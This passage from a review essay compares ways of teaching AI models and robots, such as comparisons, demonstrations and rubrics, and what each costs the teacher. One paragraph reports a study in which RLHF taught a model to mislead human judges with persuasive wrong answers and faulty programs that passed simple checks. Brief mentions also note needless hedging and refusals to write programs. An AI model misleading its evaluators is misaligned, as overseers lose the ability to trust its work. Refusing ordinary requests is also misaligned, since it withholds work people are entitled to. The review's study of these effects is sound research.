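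In practice, training through a reward model works better than training directly on human comparisons with plain DPO. The researchers trained models to summarise online posts by both routes, using the same human comparisons and the same optimisation method. On the reward-model route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy learned from the best and the worst. Its win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than plain DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same with fewer comparisons.

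They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts the policy practised on hardly helped, so more practice did not explain the advantage. But a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries almost as well as one the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. If so, the advantage should disappear when writing is as simple as judging. It fell to about one percentage point at most with two-word summaries, and vanished when the score depended on how many words a summary shared, in order, with a particular reference text. A model has to know the reference text to judge by that score, and a model that knows the text can copy it out.

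This is good evidence that a learner can get more out of comparisons by first learning to judge, at least for summaries. But both routes in these experiments began with human comparisons, so the study did not compare learning to judge with imitating written answers. Swamy and colleagues cite other work that found similar benefits in that comparison. They say their explanation held up best in their tests, but they don't claim to have proven it. The experiments measured what is easier for a neural network to learn, not how long a person takes to judge a summary or whether she judges it correctly.

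### Four emails or 500 comparisons

Comparisons do much worse when one person wants a model to write the way she does. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) proposes DITTO, a method that works with fewer than ten written examples. The model first learns to imitate the examples, then writes its own answers to the same prompts. DITTO treats the person's version as better than any of these answers, and answers from recent versions of the model as better than those from older ones. The model learns from these assumed comparisons by DPO, writes new answers and repeats the process. Like D-REX, DITTO ranks attempts without asking anyone and would treat the teacher's regular mistakes as part of what she wants.

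One of the researchers wrote four emails as demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of answers. Training the original model on 500 comparisons of its own answers did not bring it close to DITTO with the four demonstrations. The comparisons helped when the model learned to imitate the demonstrations before writing the pairs, but it would still have needed more than 500 to match DITTO. Comparisons would have saved time only if writing one email took more than 125 times as long as judging a pair, which is over 40 minutes at 20 seconds a pair.

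This is probably because the original model's emails all sounded alike. If someone who writes short, blunt messages has to choose between two emails that both open with "I hope you're well", her choice teaches the model nothing about her style.

The test used only one annotator, who had helped to invent the method, so it is weak evidence for a general ratio, and Shaikh and colleagues call it preliminary. They also ran a user study with 16 people, whom they paid 30 dollars an hour. Many were doctoral students familiar with language models. Each participant gave two demonstrations for each of two email-writing tasks. They could start from a draft by GPT-4, and they typically changed almost half of it. The participants then compared emails for two new tasks without knowing which method had written them. The win rates are averages over all these comparisons.

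| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO, trained on the four demonstrations | 68.8% |
| Ordinary imitation of the four demonstrations | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had written and revised | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 27.3% |

Describing a style in words helped a good deal but worked less well than demonstrating it with examples, even for people experienced at writing prompts. These participants liked emails modelled on their own, whereas the drivers in Basu and colleagues' study wanted a car that drove more cautiously than they did. The email writers had time to revise their demonstrations, which therefore probably showed how they wanted to write and not just how they usually do.

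Llama 2 and DITTO had different aims, so their results are compatible. An individual is the best available source of her own style, and she can produce it without special skill. Meta wanted better answers than most annotators could write, to every kind of question. Editing a draft also made the demonstrations easier to produce, and an edit is in effect a correction. Because the teaching was so narrow, models trained with DITTO forgot some general skills and often refused to write programs, although the researchers could avoid this by switching off the new training for other tasks.

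### Answer keys and scoring guides

In both cases a person has to write or judge each answer. For some tasks, she can instead specify once what counts as correct. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model receives a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, and a program computes a reward, for example by checking whether the answer matches a reference. Once a person has written a mathematics problem and its solution, she has no more work to do, even if the model makes thousands of attempts.

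In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could be trained to reason without any written demonstrations. It trained the model, R1-Zero, using rules to check its answers to mathematics problems and tests to check its programs. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained the final model, R1, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. For general requests, where no rule could check the answer, it also used reward models fitted to preferences.

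Answer keys work only for tasks with an answer to check, and only if the learner sometimes gets it right. Many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no correct answer, so comparisons are still central for these. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that includes InstructGPT's, as the dominant technique for shaping a model's behaviour after its initial training on text.

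A scoring guide, or rubric, falls between an answer key and a free choice. It lists what a good answer to a particular request should contain or avoid, with points for each item, and a language model usually does the marking. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors helped write over 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, about ten each. One criterion might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance. Developers also use rubrics in training. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported in 2025 that its Kimi K2 model had learned partly by judging its own answers against rubrics, some of them written by people.

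With a rubric, the expert does her work at the start. If a doctor spends half an hour writing one, again an invented figure, and could compare two answers in three minutes, the rubric saves her time once it replaces more than ten comparisons on the same request. But she is now writing a reward function, with all the difficulties that Booth and colleagues observed. For example, a model can learn to mention everything in the rubric in an answer that no patient would want to read.

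### When judging is hard

People can easily choose between two answers when one is clearly better. Llama 2's annotators recorded how much better their chosen answer was. Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, then tested how often the models predicted the annotators' choice on new pairs.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness choices predicted | Safety choices predicted |
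|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

In the last row, the predictions are hardly better than chance. Annotators also agreed less often when the answers were similar. Judging therefore gets harder as the learner improves, because obviously bad answers become rarer. Meta tried to keep the answers varied by taking the two from different versions of the model and varying the randomness used to generate them.

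InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. If one answer in each pair is better and each contractor independently picks it with probability p, two contractors agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 0.73 then implies that p is about 0.84, so a single judgement provides roughly 0.37 bits. If three people judge the same pair, the majority is right 93 per cent of the time and its verdict provides 0.63 bits. If each person judges a different pair, the three judgements provide 1.1 bits in total. On these assumptions it was sensible to have one contractor judge most pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did to save money. But they acknowledge that repeated judgements would have revealed where people disagree about what a good answer is.

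Collecting more judgements does not correct a mistake that all the judges make. When a user asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came partly from their instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. The contractors apparently applied this rule too widely, and the reward model learned to do the same.

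People make more serious errors when they judge long or technical answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct computer program. After training on human-style feedback, the model convinced people more often without being correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent for the questions about texts and by 18 per cent for the programs. The model learned to argue more persuasively for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

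The model was rewarded for answers that looked right, though nobody had told it to deceive. When people can't check everything, an answer that looks right is easier to produce than one that is right. More time would presumably have helped the judges, but comparing answers would then no longer be quick. To check a program properly, a person may have to do much of the work of writing it, and needs the knowledge to do so. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip answers outside their expertise, which avoids bad labels but leaves those subjects to people who must be paid more.

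### Replacing the judge with a machine

A language model can read two long answers in seconds and choose one. In 2023 Lee and colleagues at Google estimated that such judgements cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They trained one summarising model on each kind of judgement, and people liked the two models about equally. The saving is especially large when researchers need to repeat a test. Shaikh and colleagues evaluated 140 models, one for each combination of 20 authors and seven methods, and used GPT-4 to decide whose writing each text resembled.

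AI judges have biases, however. Shaikh and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 favours text like its own, and noticed that some versions did so more than others. For this reason, they had people judge the emails in their user study. The order in which a judge sees two answers can also affect its choice, so they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. This takes only extra computing time, but it doesn't correct the bias towards machine-like prose. A model trained on such judgements will learn that bias too.

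A machine that judges answers also has to predict which ones a particular group of people would prefer. In Meta's tests, GPT-4 predicted the annotators' choices about 58 per cent of the time for both helpfulness and safety. Reward models fitted to earlier choices by Meta's annotators were right 63 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 64.5 per cent for safety. GPT-4 had not seen Meta's instructions or any examples, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

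*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. Several people label the same sample. For each person in turn, the test checks whether the model matches the rest of the group about as well as that person does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it does so for at least half of them. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, met this standard against every annotator on a task called Framing, but against none on MT-Bench, where the task is to compare chatbots' answers. Newer models may well do better, but a developer needs people to label a new sample to find out.

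## Studies that measured teacher effort across forms of teaching

Designers often choose comparisons because they expect them to require less effort from the teacher than demonstrations. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly describes demonstrations and descriptions as especially demanding to give. Several studies have tested this expectation on people, with mixed results.

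### Ways to measure effort

Time per response is the time between a teacher seeing a question and submitting her answer. It converts directly into wages, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that it can also roughly indicate mental demand. But a slow answer may mean that the question was hard or only that the clip was long.

A second task can measure how much attention teaching takes. While she teaches, the participant also has to press a key whenever, for example, a circle on the screen changes colour. If teaching takes up most of her attention, she should notice the change late, so a slow reaction counts as a sign of heavy mental load. This measure doesn't depend on her own opinion of the effort, although having her hands occupied could delay the key press as much as mental load does.

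Researchers also ask people how confident they are in each answer. Low confidence may indicate poor data, but people can be confident in a wrong answer.

In the NASA-TLX questionnaire, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Many researchers simply average the six ratings. Researchers also use different scales and sometimes drop items, so scores from different studies usually can't be compared.

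### Teaching a lunar lander

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) reports a study of 144 people recruited online. Half taught a simulated lunar lander to land upright between two flags, and the other half taught a program to caption photographs. Everyone used four forms of teaching and gave five responses in each. The researchers varied the order so that no form had an advantage from coming first or last.

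| Form of teaching | Lunar lander | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | fly the lander with four keys | type a one-word caption |
| Approval | give a video of a landing a thumbs up or down | give a caption a thumbs up or down |
| Comparison | choose the better of two videos | choose the better of two captions |
| Marking | select the best part of a video | select the parts of the photograph that best justify a caption |

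While teaching, participants also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink.

In the lander game, comparing took significantly longer than demonstrating or approving, and marking took longest. People had to watch two landings to make a comparison but fly only one to demonstrate, which may explain some of the extra time. They were less confident in their comparisons than in their demonstrations. They rated marking as the hardest, most frustrating and most needlessly complex way to teach. Comparing felt harder than approving, but effort ratings for comparing and demonstrating did not differ significantly.

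At the end, participants ranked demonstration first of the four forms, followed by comparison, approval and marking. They preferred comparing to approving, even though comparing took longer and felt harder.

Participants who captioned photographs preferred approval, followed by comparison, demonstration and marking. They were most confident in the captions they had typed themselves, but still preferred other forms of teaching. Preferences may have differed between the captioning and spacecraft-landing tasks because captioning is a chore and landing a spacecraft is a game, but the study was not designed to find causes.

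The reaction times did not match participants' ratings of difficulty. In the lander game, participants reacted more slowly to the pink circle while demonstrating than while approving, but they did not rate demonstrating as significantly harder. With the photographs, they reacted fastest while marking, the form they rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slow tasks may give people more opportunities to respond to the circle. In the lander game, participants may also have reacted more slowly while demonstrating because they had to move a finger from the steering keys to another key. These reaction times are therefore hard to interpret as a measure of mental effort.

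Koppol and colleagues had expected effort to rise with the number of possible responses. A comparison has two, while even a 20-step flight with four keys to choose from at each step has over a trillion. But people presumably don't consider every possible response when they fly the lander or write a caption.

Five responses are too few to tire anyone, and the researchers chose the simplest version of each form. They also didn't train a learner on the responses, so the study cannot show whether the confident demonstrators had taught anything useful.

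Another experiment supports the finding that comparing is slow. For *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people rated about 14 clips of simulated robots per minute but made only 8.7 comparisons per minute. Since each comparison covers two clips, however, they judged more clips per minute by comparing (about 17) than by rating. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes comparisons as generally easier to supply than ratings. The two papers could both be right if ratings are quicker to give but harder to give consistently, as Christiano and colleagues found with scores.

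### Demonstration against approval

*Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Knox, Taylor and Stone, 2011) reports a pilot study of teaching by demonstration and by approval. Sixteen undergraduates taught two games, Mountain Car and Cart Pole. In Cart Pole, a cart has to move left and right to keep a pole balanced. Each student used both methods, giving demonstrations by driving with the keyboard and giving approval or disapproval by rewarding or punishing a TAMER agent. The researchers expected approval to take less mental effort, but they measured how well the agents learned, not how much effort the teaching took.

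On average, agents learned better from demonstrations than from approval in both games. But most students happened to begin with approval, 14 of 16 in Cart Pole and 9 of the 13 who finished Mountain Car, so they were judging a game they had not yet played. When the researchers looked only at the method each student used second, the difference almost disappeared. They concluded that people need more preparation to teach by approval, and recommended that teachers first learn to do the task or watch someone do it well. This preparation adds to the effort of teaching by approval, even if each press of the button is easy.

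Approval did have one advantage. The teacher watches the learner act on its own policy, so she can see what it has learned, while a demonstrator sees only her own performance. In Mountain Car, agents trained by approval later performed about as well as they had during training, while agents trained on demonstrations did consistently worse than their demonstrators.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weak. They ran no significance tests, and after 11 students had taken part, they began telling people to give feedback more often. Performance then improved with both methods, but a reminder about feedback is unlikely to explain the improvement with demonstrations.

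### Comparing clips and guiding a real arm

Moving a robot arm by hand takes physical effort, whereas flying a lander with four keys takes almost none. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports NASA-TLX scores from 12 people who had compared simulated clips of an arm carrying a mug of coffee. It compares these with scores from 12 other people, who had guided a real arm through a similar task for the researchers' earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). The scores run from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning less demanding work.

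| | Comparisons | Guiding the arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Average of the other five items | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.66 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.21 |

Physical demand is one of six equally weighted items, so its gap of 27.9 points contributes 4.7 points of the 6.8-point overall difference. The other five items together contribute about 2 points.

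The difference was not significant, but it may still be real because the study had so few participants. A rough calculation from the published test gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 points in favour of guiding the arm to about 18 points in favour of comparing. The study therefore shows that comparing takes less physical effort, but not whether it takes less effort overall.

The two groups also did different amounts of work. The people who compared clips answered 20 questions before each questionnaire. The people who guided the arm practiced first, then gave six demonstrations of about 17 seconds each, which took less than two minutes in total. The people who compared clips also had an easier job than a robot's owner would, because the robot already had demonstrations from a simulated teacher. An owner would have to give those demonstrations herself before answering any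 questions.

These results agree with the lunar lander study more than they seem to, since neither study found a significant difference between comparing and demonstrating in the mental effort people reported. The main disagreement is about physical effort, which Koppol and colleagues did not ask about.

### Does the device make the difference?

If the device explains the disagreement, changing it should change the effort of demonstrating even when the task stays the same. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests this. Eight people taught a robot arm to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a point with a probe, and wrap a cable around a fixture. They demonstrated each task in three ways: guiding the arm by hand, using a joystick, and making hand gestures that a sensor tracked. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7, and lower is better.

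| | Guiding by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to demonstrate the peg | 17 s | 26 s | 38 s |
| Time to demonstrate the probe | 20 s | 39 s | 42 s |
| Time to demonstrate the cable | 24 s | 65 s | 75 s |
| Mental demand | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Frustration | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The joystick had the lowest physical demand, at 1.6, but more than twice the mental demand of guiding by hand, because participants had to think about which button to press. All of them chose guiding by hand as the easiest method. But when the robot replayed the demonstrations, those made by joystick succeeded most often on the peg task, in 99 per cent of attempts against 88 for guiding by hand. Guiding by hand did best on the two harder tasks.

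*DexDirect* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for its own system. People had to guide the arm by moving it themselves, but they gave the system an average workload score of 2.0, against 3.1 and 3.8 for two teleoperation systems. Mental demand was 1.8, against 3.2 for the better teleoperation system, and frustration was 1.5, against 2.8.

The control device greatly affects how hard demonstrating is, but a device that takes less physical effort does not necessarily make it easier. Four keys were enough for the lander because it has only four actions. A robot arm has more to control at once, so moving it with a joystick takes more concentration. The lander was probably easy to demonstrate because it required no physical strength and little coordination.

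This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would require the same people to make comparisons and to demonstrate with each device, using the same task and questionnaire.

Short sessions may also make guiding by hand look better than it is. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students needed less practice to guide a robot arm by hand than to teleoperate it with virtual reality or a spacemouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in any direction. They preferred guiding by hand for controlling the robot but teleoperation for collecting data on a large scale. Ratings given after five demonstrations don't reflect the strain of giving hundreds. Chen reported that long hours of teleoperation are also a strain.

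### Telling the teacher what to attend to

Part of the mental effort comes from watching several things at once. Suppose the owner guides the arm through ten trips with a mug of coffee. The mug stays almost level every time, but its distance from the laptop varies from 5 to 40 centimetres. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the mug level to think about it.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues treat this variation as a clue. They extend the formula for noisily rational choice by giving each feature its own β:

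P(trajectory) proportional to exp(sum over features of β × weight × feature)

A high β means that the teacher controlled the feature reliably. If β is 0 for the distance to the laptop, the term for that distance disappears whatever its weight, so the demonstrations contain no information about how much she cares about it.

To judge whether a feature varies suspiciously, the researchers simulate demonstrators who care about different sets of features and record how much each feature varies when a demonstrator cares about it and when he doesn't. Suppose a spread like the owner's is five times as likely when a demonstrator ignores the laptop as when he cares about it. If neglect and attention were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she neglected the laptop is 5 ÷ 6, or 83 per cent. A language model filters out features that hardly anyone would consider relevant, such as the distance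 to an apple. The teacher then gets a message naming the neglected feature, and the robot asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Before each demonstration, they got the message, watched the robot's current attempt, or got no guidance. The message always named the right feature. Demonstrations given after the message improved the learned reward by about 2 per cent of the possible range, while in the other two conditions the reward became slightly worse.

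The message helped mainly because it justified weighting the new demonstrations differently. If people have just heard that the laptop is the problem, the learner can rely on their demonstrations more for the laptop than for everything else. Without that weighting, demonstrations given after the message also made the reward slightly worse. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly.

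Demonstrating did not become significantly easier with the message, since someone thinking only about the laptop still has to move the arm across the table. The overall workload was 25.6 with the message and about 28 without it. (*Asking Smarter Questions* gives 24.2 for what seems to be the same condition.) The demonstrations took about as long either way.

The message did reduce effort for comparisons, however. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, it lowered overall workload from about 25 to about 17, and participants, who could now look at one feature and ignore the other three, found the choices easier. This affects the earlier comparison with guiding the arm, because the 17.4 came from people who had received the message. Without it, comparisons scored about 25, not far below the 28 for demonstrations without guidance.

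The message also made the learned reward more accurate after ten questions, as did a change in how the robot chose its questions, and the two together helped most. With the new method, the robot kept what the demonstrations had shown about well-controlled features but discarded their evidence about the neglected one, so the most informative questions were now about that feature. This change had no measurable effect on the workload, so the robot learned more from the same human effort.

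But the learner may learn less from easier questions in the long run. In simulations where the teacher had neglected one feature, learning from focused answers peaked after a few questions and then got worse. If the owner judges only the distance to the laptop, her answers don't show how much tilt or delay she would accept to increase that distance. Some participants noticed this problem. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features. When participants ranked the conditions, the message had no significant advantage.

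### Effort per response and effort per lesson

The total effort of teaching a robot depends on how much it learns from each response. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) kept the number of responses constant and measured what the robot learned. Fifteen people, five for each of three tasks, taught a robot arm tasks such as carrying a cup close to the table, or scooping and pouring. Each person taught four learning algorithms, giving each six responses. Two algorithms learned from six demonstrations, and a third from two demonstrations and four preferences. The researchers' own algorithm learned from two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences.

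The researchers' algorithm performed significantly better than two of the alternatives on all three tasks, but better than behavioural cloning on only one. Participants did not find it significantly easier to teach, although it needed a third as many full demonstrations as behavioural cloning. They preferred it to two of the alternatives, possibly in part because the whole process took about 10 minutes, compared with more than 15 for those two.

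Since the algorithm and the form of teaching changed together, the study can't show how much the mixture contributed. With simulated teachers, though, the researchers' algorithm learned better from all three forms than from any one or two. People used corrections less than the researchers had allowed for. Those teaching by demonstration could have corrected just part of a movement, which saves effort only when most of the movement is already right. After two demonstrations, the robot was still so far off that they kept demonstrating the whole task.

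Some kinds of response take a teacher longer than others. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports how long people took to write summaries and to compare them. Comparing was about twice as fast as writing, excluding the time spent reading the original passage, and about 40 per cent faster including it. When someone read a passage once and compared three summaries of it, each comparison was nearly three times as fast as writing a summary.

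Reinforcement learning from rankings had an advantage over imitation of written summaries, and the advantage was clearer when the researchers plotted the results against estimated human time. Yet ranking three summaries provides at most 2.58 bits, while a written summary may contain thousands. Many of those thousands presumably record one writer's choice among equally good words, which a model doesn't need to learn. Information per response is therefore no better than time per response as a measure of how much a learner gains.

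A questionnaire that only the teacher fills in also doesn't measure effort that shifts to the learner, as it did with demonstrations in *Show or Tell?* (2023).

A fairer test gives each form of teaching the same amount of the teacher's time and compares the resulting policies. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this for two ways of comparing clips. Ten experts spent 21 minutes with a standard tool that shows two clips at a time, and 21 minutes with one that lets people explore and compare groups of clips. The group tool led to the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the two tools were equally good, chance alone would give the group tool seven or more wins about one time in six.

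## Combining forms of teaching and choosing the next request by cost

The owner of the mug can use more than one form of teaching. She might guide the arm through one trip, compare a few recordings, and tell the arm to keep the coffee away from the laptop. The learner then has to combine the recorded movement, her comparisons and her instruction into a single estimate of what she wants.

### One belief from many kinds of teaching

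Jeon and colleagues combine forms of teaching by treating each thing the teacher does as a noisily rational choice from a set of options. Because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a button press, the learner also needs a rule for translating every option into robot trajectories, which they call a grounding. "Keep the coffee away from the laptop" translates into all the trajectories that avoid the laptop, and its reward is the average of their rewards. Pressing an emergency stop translates into the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and leaving the button alone into the whole planned trajectory. Approval translates into the trajectory the arm followed, and disapproval into the one the teacher had expected.

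As with repeated comparisons, the learner multiplies its belief in each candidate reward function by the probability of each choice under that function:

new belief proportional to old belief × P(first choice) × P(second choice) × …

Each form of teaching can have its own β, since a person may compare trips more reliably than she steers an arm.

Suppose the arm can go across the laptop, go around it, or take a wide detour. If the owner cares about the laptop, these trips have rewards of 0, 2 and 1. If she cares only about speed, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The learner begins by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, and β is 1 throughout.

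| What the owner does | Her options | Probability if she cares about the laptop | Probability if she cares only about speed | Belief that she cares about the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guides the arm around | all three trips | 0.67 | 0.24 | 73% |
| Says "keep away from the laptop" | that, or "take the shortest way" | 0.82 | 0.18 | 92% |
| Picks the trip around in a comparison | across or around | 0.88 | 0.27 | 98% |

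In the first row, 0.67 is e² ÷ (e⁰ + e² + e¹). In the second row, the sentence covers both the trip around and the detour, so if she cares about the laptop, its reward is 1.5, compared with 0 for the shortest way.

A written reward can enter the same calculation. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They start with 1,371 candidate reward functions. A designer's written reward, which works in two training scenes, rules out many of them, but the rest still lead to different behavior in two new scenes. One improved path and one comparison then leave only candidates that produce correct behavior in all four scenes. The illustration assumes ideal answers, so it shows how the evidence combines but not how many answers a real person would need to give.

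### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Reordering the rows of the table would not change the final belief, but the order of requests can still matter because a robot that has seen a demonstration can ask better questions. For example, Merker and colleagues' robot asked about the feature that the demonstrations had neglected.

Jeon and colleagues let a learner choose its requests in simulated grid worlds. At each of ten turns, it asked for a demonstration or a comparison, whichever was expected to rule out more candidate reward functions. Demonstrations were more useful early on, and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. With both available, the learner did better on new layouts than with demonstrations alone and needed fewer turns than with comparisons alone. They point out that *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz and colleagues, 2018) had fixed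 this order by hand, training the reward model on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. Developers of language models also collect written answers before comparisons.

Atari agents can practise cheaply, but robots can't. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, therefore designed a method that makes do with little human data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so that the robot has only a few weights to learn:

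1. The teacher gives one or more demonstrations, from which the robot forms a rough belief about the weights.
2. The robot searches for the comparison with the highest information gain minus cost.
3. If even the best comparison comes out below zero, the robot stops asking.
4. Otherwise the teacher answers, the robot updates its belief, and the process returns to step 2.

An earlier version, in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), was much more efficient in numerical experiments than a standard method that used only comparisons. In the 2020 paper's three simulated tasks, one demonstration and ten answers let the robot estimate the hidden weights as well as 30 answers alone did in a driving task, 35 in a lunar lander and 20 with a robot arm. The demonstration therefore replaced 20, 25 and 10 answers respectively. If each answer takes ten seconds,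 the demonstration saves time if it takes less than 200, 250 and 100 seconds.

More demonstrations did not always help. Three worked better than one for the lander and, early on, for driving. With the arm, three worked worse than one but still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce with the arm. Several poor ones make the robot more confident in the wrong weights, so it needs more answers to correct them.

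### Why the order helps, and when it might not

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that starting with demonstrations gives at least as much information as starting with questions. The argument splits the total into two parts:

total information = information from the demonstration + information that the answers add to it

The first part is the same no matter when the owner gives her demonstration. The second can be larger if the robot sees the demonstration before it chooses its questions. Otherwise, it might ask whether she prefers the trip around the laptop to the trip across, which her demonstration would have largely answered. The robot could have asked how far it should stay from the laptop instead.

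The proof assumes that people demonstrate in the noisily rational way and that answering questions doesn't change how they do it. But an owner who has just compared 15 trips may have a clearer idea of what she wants and so give a better demonstration. The proof also requires the questions chosen after the demonstration to be at least as good, as a series, as those chosen without it. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the robot isn't guaranteed to produce the best series, because it picks questions one at a time, so the proof holds strictly only for a single question.

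In practice, it seems to matter little whether the demonstration comes before or after the questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports simulations with one perfect demonstration and 15 questions on four tasks, each repeated for 100 random reward functions. Giving the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better than giving it later. Leaving it out did much more harm, especially in the first few questions.

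### Fifteen people and a robot arm

Bıyık and colleagues tested the combination with 15 people, six of whom had experience in robotics. Each participant taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. They taught it once by giving five demonstrations, from which the robot inferred a reward, and once by giving one demonstration and answering 15 comparisons. The order was balanced across participants. The researchers had picked these numbers because they led to similar accuracy with a simulated teacher. Participants gave the demonstrations with a keyboard, and the robot then had to do the task in a slightly different scene.

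Participants judged that the robot taught with the combination did the task better, and they would rather use that system again (p < 0.05 for both). The robot taught by demonstrations alone often made no attempt to reach the goal. In several cases it had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly, and in one test scene the obstacle was closer to the robot than during teaching.

But participants did not find the combination significantly easier (p = 0.297), although many had struggled with the keyboard and the combination required only one keyboard demonstration instead of five. Several complained about the wait, because the robot took about 45 seconds to prepare each question, or more than 11 minutes for 15 questions. One participant also found the questions hard to interpret. The robot had chosen them by volume removal, the older rule that can lead to near-identical pairs.

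Bıyık and colleagues then compared that rule with information gain, with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the real arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions of each kind in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Bıyık and colleagues also mention other researchers' reports that a robot that asks only about what it still doesn't know may give its teacher the impression that it has learned nothing.

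### When to stop asking

To apply the stopping rule, the robot must measure information and cost in the same unit. Suppose each second of the owner's time costs 0.02 bits, so a ten-second question costs 0.2 bits. In the earlier example of information gain, asking her to choose between the trips across and around the laptop was expected to give 0.71 bits, well above that cost, so the robot asks. She picks the trip around, and the robot is now 95 per cent sure that she cares about the laptop. Asking again would give only 0.17 bits on average, so the robot stops. If she could answer in five seconds, the question would cost 0.1 bits and the robot would ask once more.

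Bıyık and colleagues prove that stopping at this point is best. The expected information from several answers together is at most the sum of what each would give if asked for now, so if no single question is worth the teacher's effort, no series of questions is either.

This holds for a list of questions drawn up in advance, but the robot chooses each question after hearing the last answer. In the example, there is a 9.5 per cent chance that the owner would unexpectedly pick the trip across. The robot would then be back at even odds, and another question would again be worth 0.71 bits. Including this possibility gives one more question an expected net gain of about 0.015 bits, so the rule stops slightly too early. The loss is tiny here, and looking several answers ahead would require far more computation while the teacher waited.

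In tests with simulated teachers, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* found that the rule stopped close to the best moment. Cost in those tests meant the expected difficulty of interpreting a question, rather than time, and was lower when the two trips differed mainly in one feature.

### Paying for bits in seconds

Jeon and colleagues suggest extending the calculation to the choice between forms of teaching, with a cost for each. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a robot needs 10 bits of information to know what its owner wants. Her first demonstration gives 4 bits, and later ones give 1 each because they mostly repeat the first. A comparison gives 0.5 bits and takes her 10 seconds. The table shows her total time in three situations.

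| Plan | A demonstration takes 60 seconds | A demonstration takes 300 seconds | A demonstration takes 60 seconds, and each comparison has a 45-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration and 12 comparisons | 180 s | 420 s | 720 s |
| 20 comparisons | 200 s | 200 s | 1,100 s |
| Seven demonstrations | 420 s | 2,100 s | 420 s |

Each plan is the fastest in one of the columns. The first demonstration gives as much information as eight comparisons, so when there is no waiting, it saves time if it takes less than 80 seconds. The margin in the first column is small enough that comparisons alone are faster if the owner needs even half a minute of practice before she can guide the arm.

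In the first column, a robot that always made the request with the most information, regardless of time, would ask for seven demonstrations and take 420 seconds instead of 180, because a later demonstration still gives twice as much information as a comparison. Subtracting a penalty for time helps only if the penalty is about right. At less than 0.01 bits per second, the robot would still ask for seven demonstrations, and at slightly more than 0.05, it would stop after the first one, with 4 of the 10 bits it needs. Dividing each request's information by the time it takes needs no penalty and gives the fastest plan here, but it doesn't tell the robot when to stop.

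### Planning for more than one task

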